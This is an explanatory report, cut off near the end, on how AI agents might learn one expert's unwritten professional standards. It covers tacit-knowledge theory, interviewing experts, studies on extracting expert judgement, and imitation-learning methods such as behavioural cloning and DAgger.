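# Teaching an AI agent to work to one professional's standards

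## What does an agent learn when it learns how one person works?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as opening files, drafting and editing documents, running code and sending messages. Developers train the underlying models on text and ratings from a very large number of people, so a new agent works to a general idea of competent work. But a professional who hands work to it usually wants that work done as she would do it, or at least in a way she would put her name to. This report calls her the directing expert, the one person whose standards the agent has to meet. She has probably never written most of those standards down, which makes them difficult to meet.

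An editor at a research institute, for example, decides whether the institute may publish each finished report or must return it to its author. One day she receives a report on flood insurance. She opens the methods appendix before the summary, sees that the headline figure is based on a survey of a single coastal county, and returns the report with a two-line note asking the author to narrow the title.

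An agent with access to all this could take away four different things:

- **Facts.** The survey covered one county, and this author has had a report returned before.
- **Procedure.** She reads the appendix first. More broadly, this is her method of working: what she notices, in what order she acts, and when she stops or asks someone.
- **Standards.** A title may not claim more than the data support. A standard is whatever she would accept or reject as good work, whether or not it exists in writing.
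- **Surface style.** Her notes run to two lines and have no greeting.

An agent could copy a person's style exactly and still send curt two-line notes about the wrong reports. It could also open every appendix first, as the person does, without knowing what to look for. It can judge whether the flood report should go out only if it has learned the person's standard.

Engineers make similar distinctions when they build such systems. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a memory for facts and preferences, a library of skills for multi-step procedures, and a set of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a piece of work. A preference for bold figure titles goes into the memory, alongside plain facts, which is sensible if bold titles are only a habit. But if the editor would send a report back because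 a figure title wasn't bold, the preference belongs with her standards.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of why such standards stay unwritten. He began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In this tradition, tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, calls Polanyi's slogan gnomic because it could mean either that we cannot tell the thing now or that we can never tell it.

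Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues for the slogan by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the ride, so she has focal awareness of it. She has only subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular adjustments that keep her upright, which she knows by what they contribute to the ride and cannot list. If she turns her full attention to the adjustments, she can no longer ride properly, as a batsman misses the stroke when he looks at the bat instead of the ball. People also recognise faces by relying on features they cannot list. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from slides of 550 facial features, but the composite served only as one clue among others.

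The editor's judgement fits this pattern. She focuses on whether the report is sound, and relies on cues such as a suspiciously round number or a caveat that appears in chapter four but not in the summary.

Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that switching attention to the details makes knowledge less tacit. But he denies that a list of the parts amounts to the skill, because the learner must still discover how to coordinate them. When instruction succeeds, it is because the pupil has worked out what the teacher's words left out. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. A checklist from the editor could therefore include real cues without showing an agent how to weigh them against each other. Whether experts can even name their cues correctly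 is a separate question for psychology. Polanyi's argument doesn't rule out learning from examples, and his medical students learn by practising under a teacher.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three kinds, according to what keeps it tacit.

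Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. The editor may never mention that one outside contributor recycles old figures, because she assumes everyone knows. Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with human bodies and brains, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle or type without looking at the keys. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living and working in that society. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins considers the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable to be collective. The editor makes much the same judgement about reports.

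Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that they cannot spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". He adds that he is not making a prophecy. He also insists the three usually occur together, so it would be a mistake to assign the editor's whole skill to one of them.

Relational and somatic knowledge leave very different traces in office work. Relational knowledge turns up in emails, margin comments and answers to a new colleague's questions, and an agent could often get it by asking. Secrets are the exception, since people who keep them avoid leaving traces. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) objects that relational knowledge is not really tacit, because the person who has it knows it explicitly and has merely not shared it. That may be a fair philosophical objection, and it is encouraging for anyone training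 an agent. Somatic knowledge leaves little trace. A screen recording might show an editor pausing over a chart, but not what her eye picked out. Other somatic knowledge, such as how her fingers find the keys, doesn't affect her verdict.

Collective knowledge shows in decisions. Nobody at the institute can state how much uncertainty a publishable report may carry, but years of accepted and returned reports show the rough limit, as does the field's published literature. A language model has already trained on much of that literature. It is hard to say whether the model has the knowledge as a result or only traces of it, but we can compare its judgments with the editor's without answering that question.

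In the 1970s, Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. All those who succeeded had personal contact with someone who knew more. Some of them built in a short electrical lead, which turned out to be crucial, only because the design they were copying had one. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge of any kind, since apparently nobody knew that the length of the lead mattered. An agent that copies the editor's files may likewise pick up a feature that matters but that nobody has noticed. It may just as easily pick up a habit that serves no purpose.

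The scheme also seems to have no place for individual, intellectual tacit knowledge, as Soler and Zwart (2015) point out in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*. If the editor is stricter about titles than anyone else in her field and cannot quite say why, her strictness is neither a bodily skill nor something society shares. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people understand and interpret can provide the explanation without the "collective" part. Both criticisms are consistent with the editor having learned much of her trade from other people, so her colleagues' decisions carry some information about hers, but the agent needs evidence from her for the part that is hers alone.

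### What the agent has to go on

That evidence includes demonstrations, which are records of the editor doing the task, such as a finished document or a screen recording. It also includes corrections, which are the editor's edits to the agent's work, comments on it or rejections of it.

| Evidence | What the agent receives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Published reports, and her notes on the ones she returned | The order in which she read, and everything she checked and found to be fine |
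| Recorded actions | The files she opened, her searches, her pauses | What she was looking for, and what she noticed without clicking on anything |
| Explanations | Her answers to questions, any guidelines she has written | Cues she relies on without attending to them; the account may also be wrong |
| Corrections | Her changes to a draft note, or a reversed verdict | Often the reason, and whether the change applies to this report or to all reports |
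| Approvals | A verdict that she let stand | Whether she agreed, put up with it, or did not look |

How she can give feedback also limits what the agent receives. Most systems take feedback as typed messages. Wang and colleagues let people edit the agent's files directly as well, because some changes are easier to make than to describe. People can also use their interface to change the agent's plan and mark each criterion as pass or fail.

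Approvals are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal from the company Pheo for a system of this kind, Weber and Taneja (2026) warn that a low rate of corrections can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They also concede that many different accounts of a professional's method will fit any finite set of observations. For example, the editor might have returned the flood report because of a rule about titles, a rule about single-county surveys, or a poor opinion of the author. Her two-line note removes most of the doubt, but an agent that received only the verdict would not have the note.

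### Policies and reward functions

Researchers describe what the agent should take from this evidence in two main ways.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. For a report whose data don't fully support its title, the editor's policy might be to return it with probability 0.95 and publish it with probability 0.05. A policy describes what she does but doesn't include her reasons.

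A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much, on the best available estimate, the expert values them. Suppose that for the editor a sound report in print is worth +1, a seriously flawed report in print is worth −9, and a returned report is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.) If *p* is the chance that the report in front of her has a serious flaw, publishing it is worth on average

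(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−9) = 1 − 10*p*,

which is above zero only when *p* is below one in ten. So she publishes when she is more than 90 per cent sure. If a flawed report cost her only 4, she would publish at anything above 80 per cent.

When circumstances change, a correct reward function still applies, but a policy copied from past decisions may not. Suppose the institute hires a fact-checker who catches most errors after the editor has finished. The editor's values haven't changed, so her reward function stays the same, but she can now let more reports through, and a policy copied from last year's decisions would be too strict. However, the agent may not be able to work out her reward function from her choices alone.

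A professional's standard is not quite the same as a reward function or a policy learned from her records. A reward function is an attempt to write the standard as numbers. The policy describes her behaviour, which can depart from her standard, as when she approves a report at six on a Friday evening that she would have returned on Monday.

### Why other people's ratings do not settle it

Developers commonly teach a language model what good work looks like by collecting comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, which makes a preference pair. In the standard version, training fits a score *r* to each output so that the probability of a rater choosing A over B is

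1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

and then adjusts the model towards outputs with high scores.

Suppose 100 people compare two summaries of the flood report, one that states a firm conclusion and one that spells out the limits of the survey. Eighty choose the firm one, and the editor is among the twenty who choose the other. The best fit puts the firm summary's score higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. That single difference represents all 100 raters and doesn't show who chose which summary, so training on it pushes the model towards firm summaries for everyone, including the editor.

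Weber and Taneja make the general claim that training on aggregated preferences aligns a model to a population and not to one professional's method. They don't prove this, and it is true more of the data that developers usually use than of the mathematics, since the same formula would fit the editor if every comparison came from her. Wang and colleagues do something close to this when they train an agent on pairs made from one person's sessions, with the agent's first attempt as the worse output and the version the person ended up with as the better one. However, one busy editor produces far fewer comparisons than a large pool of raters.

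She may also be right to differ from the pool. Most of the eighty may not know that one coastal county tells you little about the rest of the country. If insurers set premiums by the institute's reports, a title that claims too much also does more damage at the institute than it would in a magazine. And open-ended work often has several good answers that can't be combined. Wang and colleagues observe that practitioners' expertise can conflict, and mention one expert who favours enumeration where another avoids it. Similarly, one editor might want each caveat beside the claim it qualifies, while another might want clean text with a full section on limitations at the end, and a report with half its caveats in each place would satisfy neither.

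This does not make her right whenever she disagrees. If she has misremembered a rule of statistics, the statisticians are right, and an agent that copies her faithfully will copy the mistake. The agent has the most reason to follow her when the facts don't settle the decision and she is responsible for the result.

### Fidelity, drift and generalisation

Three tests determine whether an agent has learned the editor's standard. One is fidelity, which is how closely its decisions match those she would make or endorse. The definition includes decisions she would endorse because an agent that returned the Friday evening report would have met her standard while departing from her record.

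Drift is a gap that opens over time between the agent's behaviour and her current standards. It can open even if the agent doesn't change. For example, she may become much stricter about survey data after an embarrassing retraction, so that an agent that matched her perfectly in March is too lenient by June.

Generalisation is whether what the agent learned holds for tasks and people outside the original evidence, such as when the institute publishes its first interactive map or a second editor covers her leave. An agent that had in effect memorised her last two hundred verdicts could do well on the next flood report but have nothing to guide its work on the map.

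## Can experts explain their own judgement?

The obvious way to learn a person's standards is to ask her. AI researchers tried this on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions with hand-written rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built to identify serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly that if a bloodstream infection had no other known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*. This conclusion had a weight of 0.7 on a scale that went up to 1.

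Developers got rules like this largely by interviewing specialists. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the general process as a loop in which developers learn the basics of the field, choose experts, interview them, turn the answers into code, look for gaps and contradictions, and revise. The process was slow and expensive. The most experienced people were often too busy to take part, and less talkative experts might not want to, however skilled they were.

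Researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Tom Gruber worked on it as a graduate student in the 1980s, and *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website, gives it as the main reason expert systems never became widespread. A language model makes some of the work easier because it can interview the expert and write up the answers, but it still depends on the expert having good answers.

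### Asking about a case

If someone asks the editor how she decides whether to publish a report, she will probably say that she checks whether the evidence supports the claims. That's true, but an agent can't do much with it. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly interviews, for finding out what skilled people notice and decide while they work. In one of these, the Critical Decision Method, the interviewer asks about a single difficult case that the expert has handled. According to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website, Klein and his colleagues developed it with fireground commanders in the 1980s, in a project for the US Army Research Institute.

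The method extends an older one, the critical incident technique. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists the main stages of such an interview. Suppose that last spring the editor held back a report on hospital waiting times the day before publication, although two reviewers had approved it. The interview might go like this:

1. The interviewer and the editor choose the case. It suits the method because it was unusual and because the outcome depended on her judgement.
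2. She tells the story from beginning to end. Her version is short: the numbers looked wrong, so she rang the author and stopped publication.
3. They build a timeline of what happened and what she was thinking. At 2.10 she opened the appendix, which listed 41 hospitals. At 2.25 she reached a chart that covered 38 and took the difference for a typing error. At 2.40 she looked up the missing three, found that they were the largest in the sample, and began to doubt the headline figure.
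4. They pick out the moments that need a closer look. The best one here is between 2.25 and 2.40, when she stopped believing in the typing error.
5. The interviewer asks detailed questions about that moment. What made her look up the missing hospitals? Had she seen anything like it before? What else did she consider doing? If the three had been small clinics, would she still have stopped publication? (She says she would have asked for a footnote.)
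6. The interviewer asks what a less experienced editor would have done. She thinks a newcomer would have changed 38 to 41 and moved on.

Gary Klein's website describes the method as going over the same incident in several sweeps, and in this example the useful material comes out only in the later ones. According to Klein and MacGregor, such an interview produces an inventory of the critical cues, an account of how the expert's understanding of the situation developed, and a classification of how she made each decision. An agent could use the result fairly directly. When two counts of the same sample disagree, it should find out which cases are missing before treating the difference as a slip, and hold the report if those cases could change the main finding.

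However, the editor is describing an afternoon several months ago. The log of files she opened shows that she looked up three hospitals at 2.40, but it doesn't record what she was thinking at 2.25. She may have worked out the reason afterwards.

### How much experts leave out

Several studies have measured how much experts, often surgeons, omit when they describe a task. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California as they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps they drew up after interviewing three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71 per cent), 14 of the 27 actions (51 per cent) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions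 (73 per cent).

The researchers also interviewed the three teachers using cognitive task analysis. Unprompted, the teachers described an average of 20 of the 46 steps. With prompting, the average rose to 31. The 11 additional steps were tacit only in Collins's relational sense, because the teachers could describe them once asked the right questions. The other 15 are harder to interpret, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to copy one person. Some may be steps the teachers take but can't describe. But the list came from other surgeons, so some may be steps these teachers don't take.

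Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The interview gave a more complete and accurate account than theirs, but with only one interviewee it's impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the method and how much to the surgeon.

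The 70 per cent figure has become something of a rule of thumb. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) states it as a general fact about experts, but in the description of a course that teaches the method. *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* (Clark, 2014) adds that people learn 45 per cent more on average from teaching based on these interviews than from teaching based on other task analysis. Both claims come from people who have worked on the method for years, and the two surgical studies involved only a few surgeons and one operation each. An editor works with words all day and may be better at describing her work than a surgeon is. It seems safe to assume that she will still leave out a lot, and that her account of her decisions will be at least as incomplete as her account of her actions, but there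 is no good basis for estimating how much she will omit.

### The Minnesota experiment

Another option is to have a language model explain the expert's behaviour instead of asking her to. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Minnesota with maths tutors.

Their material came from an earlier project by another team, which had collected 700 short tutoring exchanges with children in first to fifth grade. Each exchange ends with a child's mistake and is paired with two replies, the novice tutor's and the one an expert teacher would have given. In one, the tutor says that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats. The earlier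 team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three accounts of how expert teachers decide what to say. It wrote one from its training alone. For the other two it was given 320 exchanges with both replies, and one of these accounts was also limited to three steps, to match the tutors' framework. The study had five conditions: the three accounts, the tutors' framework, and no guidance.

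In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one kind of guidance or none, looked at three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring only. The researchers subtracted each novice's score from the score of the expert's reply to the same mistake, so a smaller gap means the novice did better.

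| Guidance | Study 1: points above GPT-4o with no guidance | Study 2: number of novices | Study 2: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 | 0.84 |
| The tutors' own three-step framework | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, no exchanges seen | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account from the exchanges, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's account from the exchanges, any length | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

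The last kind of guidance beat the tutors' framework by 0.25 points in the first study and 0.52 in the second, both statistically significant differences. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, but the margin of error is wide, and Cho and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove the two groups equal.

The researchers take their findings as confirmation of Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, but the details make that less certain. Most of the extracted guidance's advantage was in caring. In the second study it scored 0.82 points higher than the framework on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. In GPT-4o's eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort and ends with encouragement. The tutors had mentioned encouragement too, and the framework lists it as one of about ten strategies to choose from. So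 they could describe the strategy, but the framework didn't convey how often and how early good tutors use it. This is closer to the problem of weighing cues that Polanyi's medical students faced than to knowledge nobody can express. The framework may also have lost some of what the tutors said, because the earlier team wrote it.

The format of the guidance probably also mattered. When GPT-4o saw the same exchanges but was limited to three steps, its guidance helped novices no more than the tutors' framework did. In an extra test, GPT-4o wrote replies using general tutoring tips from two American colleges. Overall, these replies scored about as well as those based on the extracted guidance. The replies based on the extracted guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, while those based on one of the tip sheets scored higher on caring.

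Cho and colleagues also repeated the first study with other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, guidance from the exchanges again beat the tutors' framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance those models wrote without seeing any exchanges. Newer models may have already learned in training most of what good maths tutors have in common. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the tutors' framework did better than anything the model wrote.

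Model ratings are another weak point, since GPT-4o was marking replies that it had written or that followed its own advice. The researchers also had Grok 4 Fast, a model from a different company, score the replies, and the results were similar. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Neither the model ratings nor the human ratings measure whether a child learned anything.

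The ratings have a more basic problem for the editor's purposes. By subtraction, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance, so the scale can't show whether a reply is what a particular expert would have written. The experiment also pooled many teachers, so GPT-4o extracted at best their shared practice. An agent could still use the technique of showing a model a novice's reply next to an expert's and asking it to explain the difference. The institute has plenty of similar pairs in its files, such as the title an author submitted and the title the editor insisted on. But the experiment did not show that this technique recovers one person's standards.

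### What Bridgewater's investors could put into words

The investment firm Bridgewater ran a comparison that is closer to the editor's work, because it was about deciding which documents deserve attention. The press version is striking. In a *Financial Times* column, O'Connor, in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, reports that leading language models were right only about 50 per cent of the time, that better prompts didn't help, and that a smaller model reached about 85 per cent after the firm fine-tuned it with its experts' help. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's own parameters.)

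Bridgewater's own paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), gives the same two figures but a different account of the prompts. Prompts that only stated the task reached 50 per cent. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and suggested changes to some of the tasks, and accuracy rose to the mid-70s. The best prompted model reached 78.2 per cent and the fine-tuned model 84.7 per cent. So the experts' explanations added about 25 points, and fine-tuning added another 6.5 over the best prompted model. The last few points mattered because the firm's investors wanted at least 80 per cent accuracy before they would trust such a system in their daily work.

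The experts improved the models' results by explaining a distinction that the original two groups missed. News of a small company's stock market flotation, for example, is about finance but is of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore had the models sort articles into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The editor might similarly find that "publish or return" leaves out a third category, such as reports that are sound but not worth publishing under the institute's name.

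The experts' unspoken judgement also doesn't account for the whole 84.7 per cent. The firm started with labels from non-expert outside workers, and many of these labels turned out to be wrong. So the firm trained a model on them and sent the experts only the documents where the model's output still differed from the training label. No expert would have seen a wrong label that the model had learned to reproduce.

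The training technique mattered too. In Thinking Machines Lab's version of the report, the open model that Bridgewater started from scored 44.8 per cent. A first round of standard training raised that to 73.5 per cent, roughly what the other models had scored with written instructions. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the training method. Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service that Bridgewater used, and The Decoder points out in *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* that the numbers come from the companies' own internal evaluation.

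Three of the six tasks were to judge whether a document was relevant. The other three mainly involved separating boilerplate from new material, which takes less of an investor's judgement. As in Minnesota, the standard was a group's. Bridgewater's results therefore suggest that experts can explain a large part of their judgement if they work at it, and that examples can add something they didn't manage to explain. It is unknown how much of their judgement a single editor could explain and how much examples would add.

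### What to ask the editor

Past decisions are good evidence of how strict the editor is and how she weighs one fault against another, which are the things people find hardest to state, but they reveal little about her reasons, as with the flood report. Asking her why she returned it can settle the question, or at least give the agent an answer it can check. If she says she returns every report based on a single county, her files should contain no published reports of that kind.

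Exceptions are also hard to find in the files because the relevant case may never have come up. She may accept a single-county survey as long as the title names the county. But if no author has submitted such a report, the files contain no decision about one, and an agent that has seen only returned reports will probably return the first one it receives.

Interviewing the editor is most useful for rare cases. Klein and MacGregor argue that expertise often shows only in a field's unusual cases, because many trained people can handle the routine ones. The editor may have two hundred ordinary verdicts on file and only one case in which a company threatened to sue. An interviewer can spend an hour on that case, and can also invent others and ask what she would do. Her answers about invented cases are only predictions of her own behaviour, so they deserve less weight than what she has actually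 done, but they may be the only evidence available for a situation that has never come up.

Interviews and observation also work well together. In research published as a book in 1989, Gruber used a program that followed experts through a task and prompted them to justify their decisions. In one experiment, it interviewed a cardiac surgeon about how to treat a patient with signs of heart disease. The program needed some background knowledge of diagnosis to offer the surgeon a sensible way to work on the case. Current language models have that kind of knowledge in most fields.

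Interviews still take up the expert's time. Bridgewater sends its experts only disputed documents, which suggests a way to save some of it. The agent could predict the editor's verdicts on old reports whose outcomes it hasn't seen, and the interviewer could ask her only about the ones it got wrong. It would be worth adding a few that it got right, since the agent could reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as returning the flood report because of who wrote it.

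## Can an agent learn by copying an expert's actions?

An editor's account of her own judgement will have gaps, so an agent could instead learn from what she does. In imitation learning, someone records her at work and a program learns to choose the action she chose in each situation. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction from labelled examples, much as a program learns to read handwriting from samples labelled with the correct letters.

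Each example pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that the expert took. The situation might be a report open at its methods appendix, and the action might be to search for the sample size. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded actions. The penalty increases as the policy gives a lower probability to what the editor did. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, while a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The formula ignores whether the action was good, so her recorded mistakes count as much as her best decisions.

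In an early example, *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged pilots' actions in a flight simulator and gave the log to a program that turned it into a decision tree, a branching set of if-then tests. They ran the tree as an autopilot, which had to follow a strict flight plan. They trained a separate model for each pilot to avoid mixing different ways of flying.

Autopilots of this kind could complete a flight, but their rules mapped the aircraft's state directly to control movements, and people found them hard to understand. The autopilots also performed poorly with noise. A pilot who flies well provides few examples of how to recover from trouble, so a clone has little to learn from when it goes off course.

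### How small errors grow

Suppose an agent picks the editor's action 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches her at every step of a 50-step task is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. For a 100-step task, the chance is about 37 per cent.

This wouldn't matter much if the agent were just as reliable after a mistake. But suppose that at step 8 it opens an old draft of the report. It will now check every figure against the wrong tables, and the editor's records contain no example of how to notice this, because she opened the right draft. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way because a policy's own actions affect which situations it meets next. They proved a limit on the damage:

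J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is a policy's total cost over the task, where each step costs at most 1. π* is the expert's policy, T is the number of steps, and ε is the agent's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. With 50 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, T²ε is 25, so in the worst case the agent could get an average of 25 more steps wrong than the expert.

An average error rate of 1 per cent doesn't show where the errors fall. Over 50 steps, an agent has that average if it gets the first step wrong half the time and makes no other errors in the situations the expert encounters. If a wrong first step ruins the whole task, the agent gets 25 steps wrong on average. If the errors are spread evenly and the first one ruins everything after it, the average is about 11 wrong steps, and about 37 for a 100-step task. If errors had no effect on later steps, the averages would be half a step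 for the 50-step task and one step for the 100-step task.

Language-model agents can go wrong in a similar way. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet in a simulated house. It began sensibly, by going to the toilet and searching the shelves, but then started issuing commands about a drawer that didn't exist. The researchers found that such agents often strayed further after going off course. The agent ran on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the example is poor evidence of how often current agents have this problem.

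### Labelling the agent's own mistakes

One solution is to collect examples from the situations the agent gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". With the editor as the expert, it would work as follows:

1. The editor does the task several times, and the agent trains on the recordings.
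2. The agent does the task itself. In early rounds she can take over some of the steps, so that a poor first version doesn't waste her time in situations that a better one would never reach.
3. For every situation the agent met, the editor gives the action she would have taken. When it is looking at the old draft, for example, she would say "check the date and open the current version".
4. The new examples go into the same dataset as the old ones.
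5. The agent trains again on the whole dataset.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, and at the end the developers keep the version that does best on tasks they have set aside for testing.

With enough rounds, the additional cost is at most about *u*Tε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate on the situations in the combined dataset, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong step takes at most two steps to repair, the bound for the 50-step task falls from 25 to 1, plus the constant. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as an error in an email already sent to the author. Then *u* can be as large as the length of the whole task, and the guarantee is no better than before.

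DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time. Ten rounds of twenty 50-step tasks would require 10,000 judgements from the editor. At ten seconds each, that is nearly 28 hours, and the number of rounds needed in theory rises with the length of the task. Many of the judgements would also be about situations she would never have got into. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in one test, on the game Super Mario Bros., because their "expert" was a planning program that could label any number of situations. An editor's ordinary corrections to an agent's work provide some of the same information and take less of her time.

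### When plain copying is enough

For years the quadratic bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning can do much better than that bound suggests under certain conditions. Ross and Bagnell had assumed a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues analysed each demonstration as a whole and asked how well an agent can do after a given number of them.

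Their main result applies to a consistent expert, one who always does the same thing in the same situation. Training must use the logarithmic penalty given above, and the agent must use one policy throughout the task instead of learning a separate one for each step. The set of policies it can learn must also include the expert's own and must not be too complex for the number of demonstrations. The gap between the agent's score and the expert's then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If the total score stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the guarantee doesn't depend on length. Under the same conditions, no interactive method can improve on plain cloning in general.

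A language model easily meets the first two conditions, since it normally trains with a logarithmic penalty and uses the same parameters at every step. The third is harder to meet, because if the editor returns a report over something an author told her on the phone, a policy that sees only her files can't represent what she did. She also isn't perfectly consistent, and Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth can return for inconsistent experts unless mistakes are recoverable.

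Foster and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, in which the cloned policy did no worse on longer tasks. The experts in these experiments were programs, not people. They think interaction with the expert probably does help in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well. For the editor, this suggests starting with plain recordings and saving her time for the places where the agent goes wrong.

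### Copying with a language model

The quickest way to have a language model copy someone is to put examples in the prompt. The editor might supply three old reports with her notes on them, followed by the new report. This method, called context adaptation, changes the model's input without changing its parameters. It works with very few examples, and she can undo it by deleting them. But the prompt has limited room, and the model has to infer what her notes have in common from only three reports.

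Fine-tuning, by contrast, adapts the model's weights. For an agent, the objective is the same cloning formula, but the situation now includes the instruction and everything that has happened in the task so far. In the version Kaur and colleagues describe, each step of a demonstration contains a short piece of reasoning followed by an action, and the agent learns to produce both. An editor's recordings contain only the actions. If a model fills in the reasoning afterwards, the agent will learn that model's guess about why she took those actions.

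Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can also fail because the model may memorise them. DITTO, a method from 2024, makes better use of a few demonstrations by ranking them above the model's own outputs. Suppose the editor supplies seven notes, each on a different report. The model writes ten notes of its own for each report, and training treats the editor's note as better than all ten. This produces 70 preference pairs without the editor having to compare any notes.

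The weakness is that the model's notes will differ from hers in many ways at once. Hers are two lines with no greeting, and the model may learn this before it learns anything about why she returned the reports. The ranking also treats her version as always better, which is safe for matching her style but less safe for judging a note's quality.

In one later variation on this idea, Wang and colleagues pair the agent's first attempt with the person's final version of the same work, so the differences are more likely to be ones the person cared about.

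An agent could also learn from other people first. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about chess, tested this by training a language model on 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, and then adapting it to new authors. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a new author's text, the model's perplexity was 16.5, against 16.8 for a model that had not been trained on the first 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better, but this improvement is very small and concerns only prose style.

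### How to present a demonstration

A recording of computer work is a long list of clicks and keystrokes, and someone has to decide how to arrange it before putting it in a prompt. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested whether the arrangement matters, using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on 85 Google Slides tasks.

One of their tasks was to make a title bold and change its font size to 36 points. The flat version of the demonstration lists seven actions, starting with a click on the title and two keyboard shortcuts. The hierarchical version groups the same actions under three headings: select the title, apply bold, and set the font size. A program adds the headings. The researchers also tried adding labels for the type of action and notes on what should be true before and after each group.

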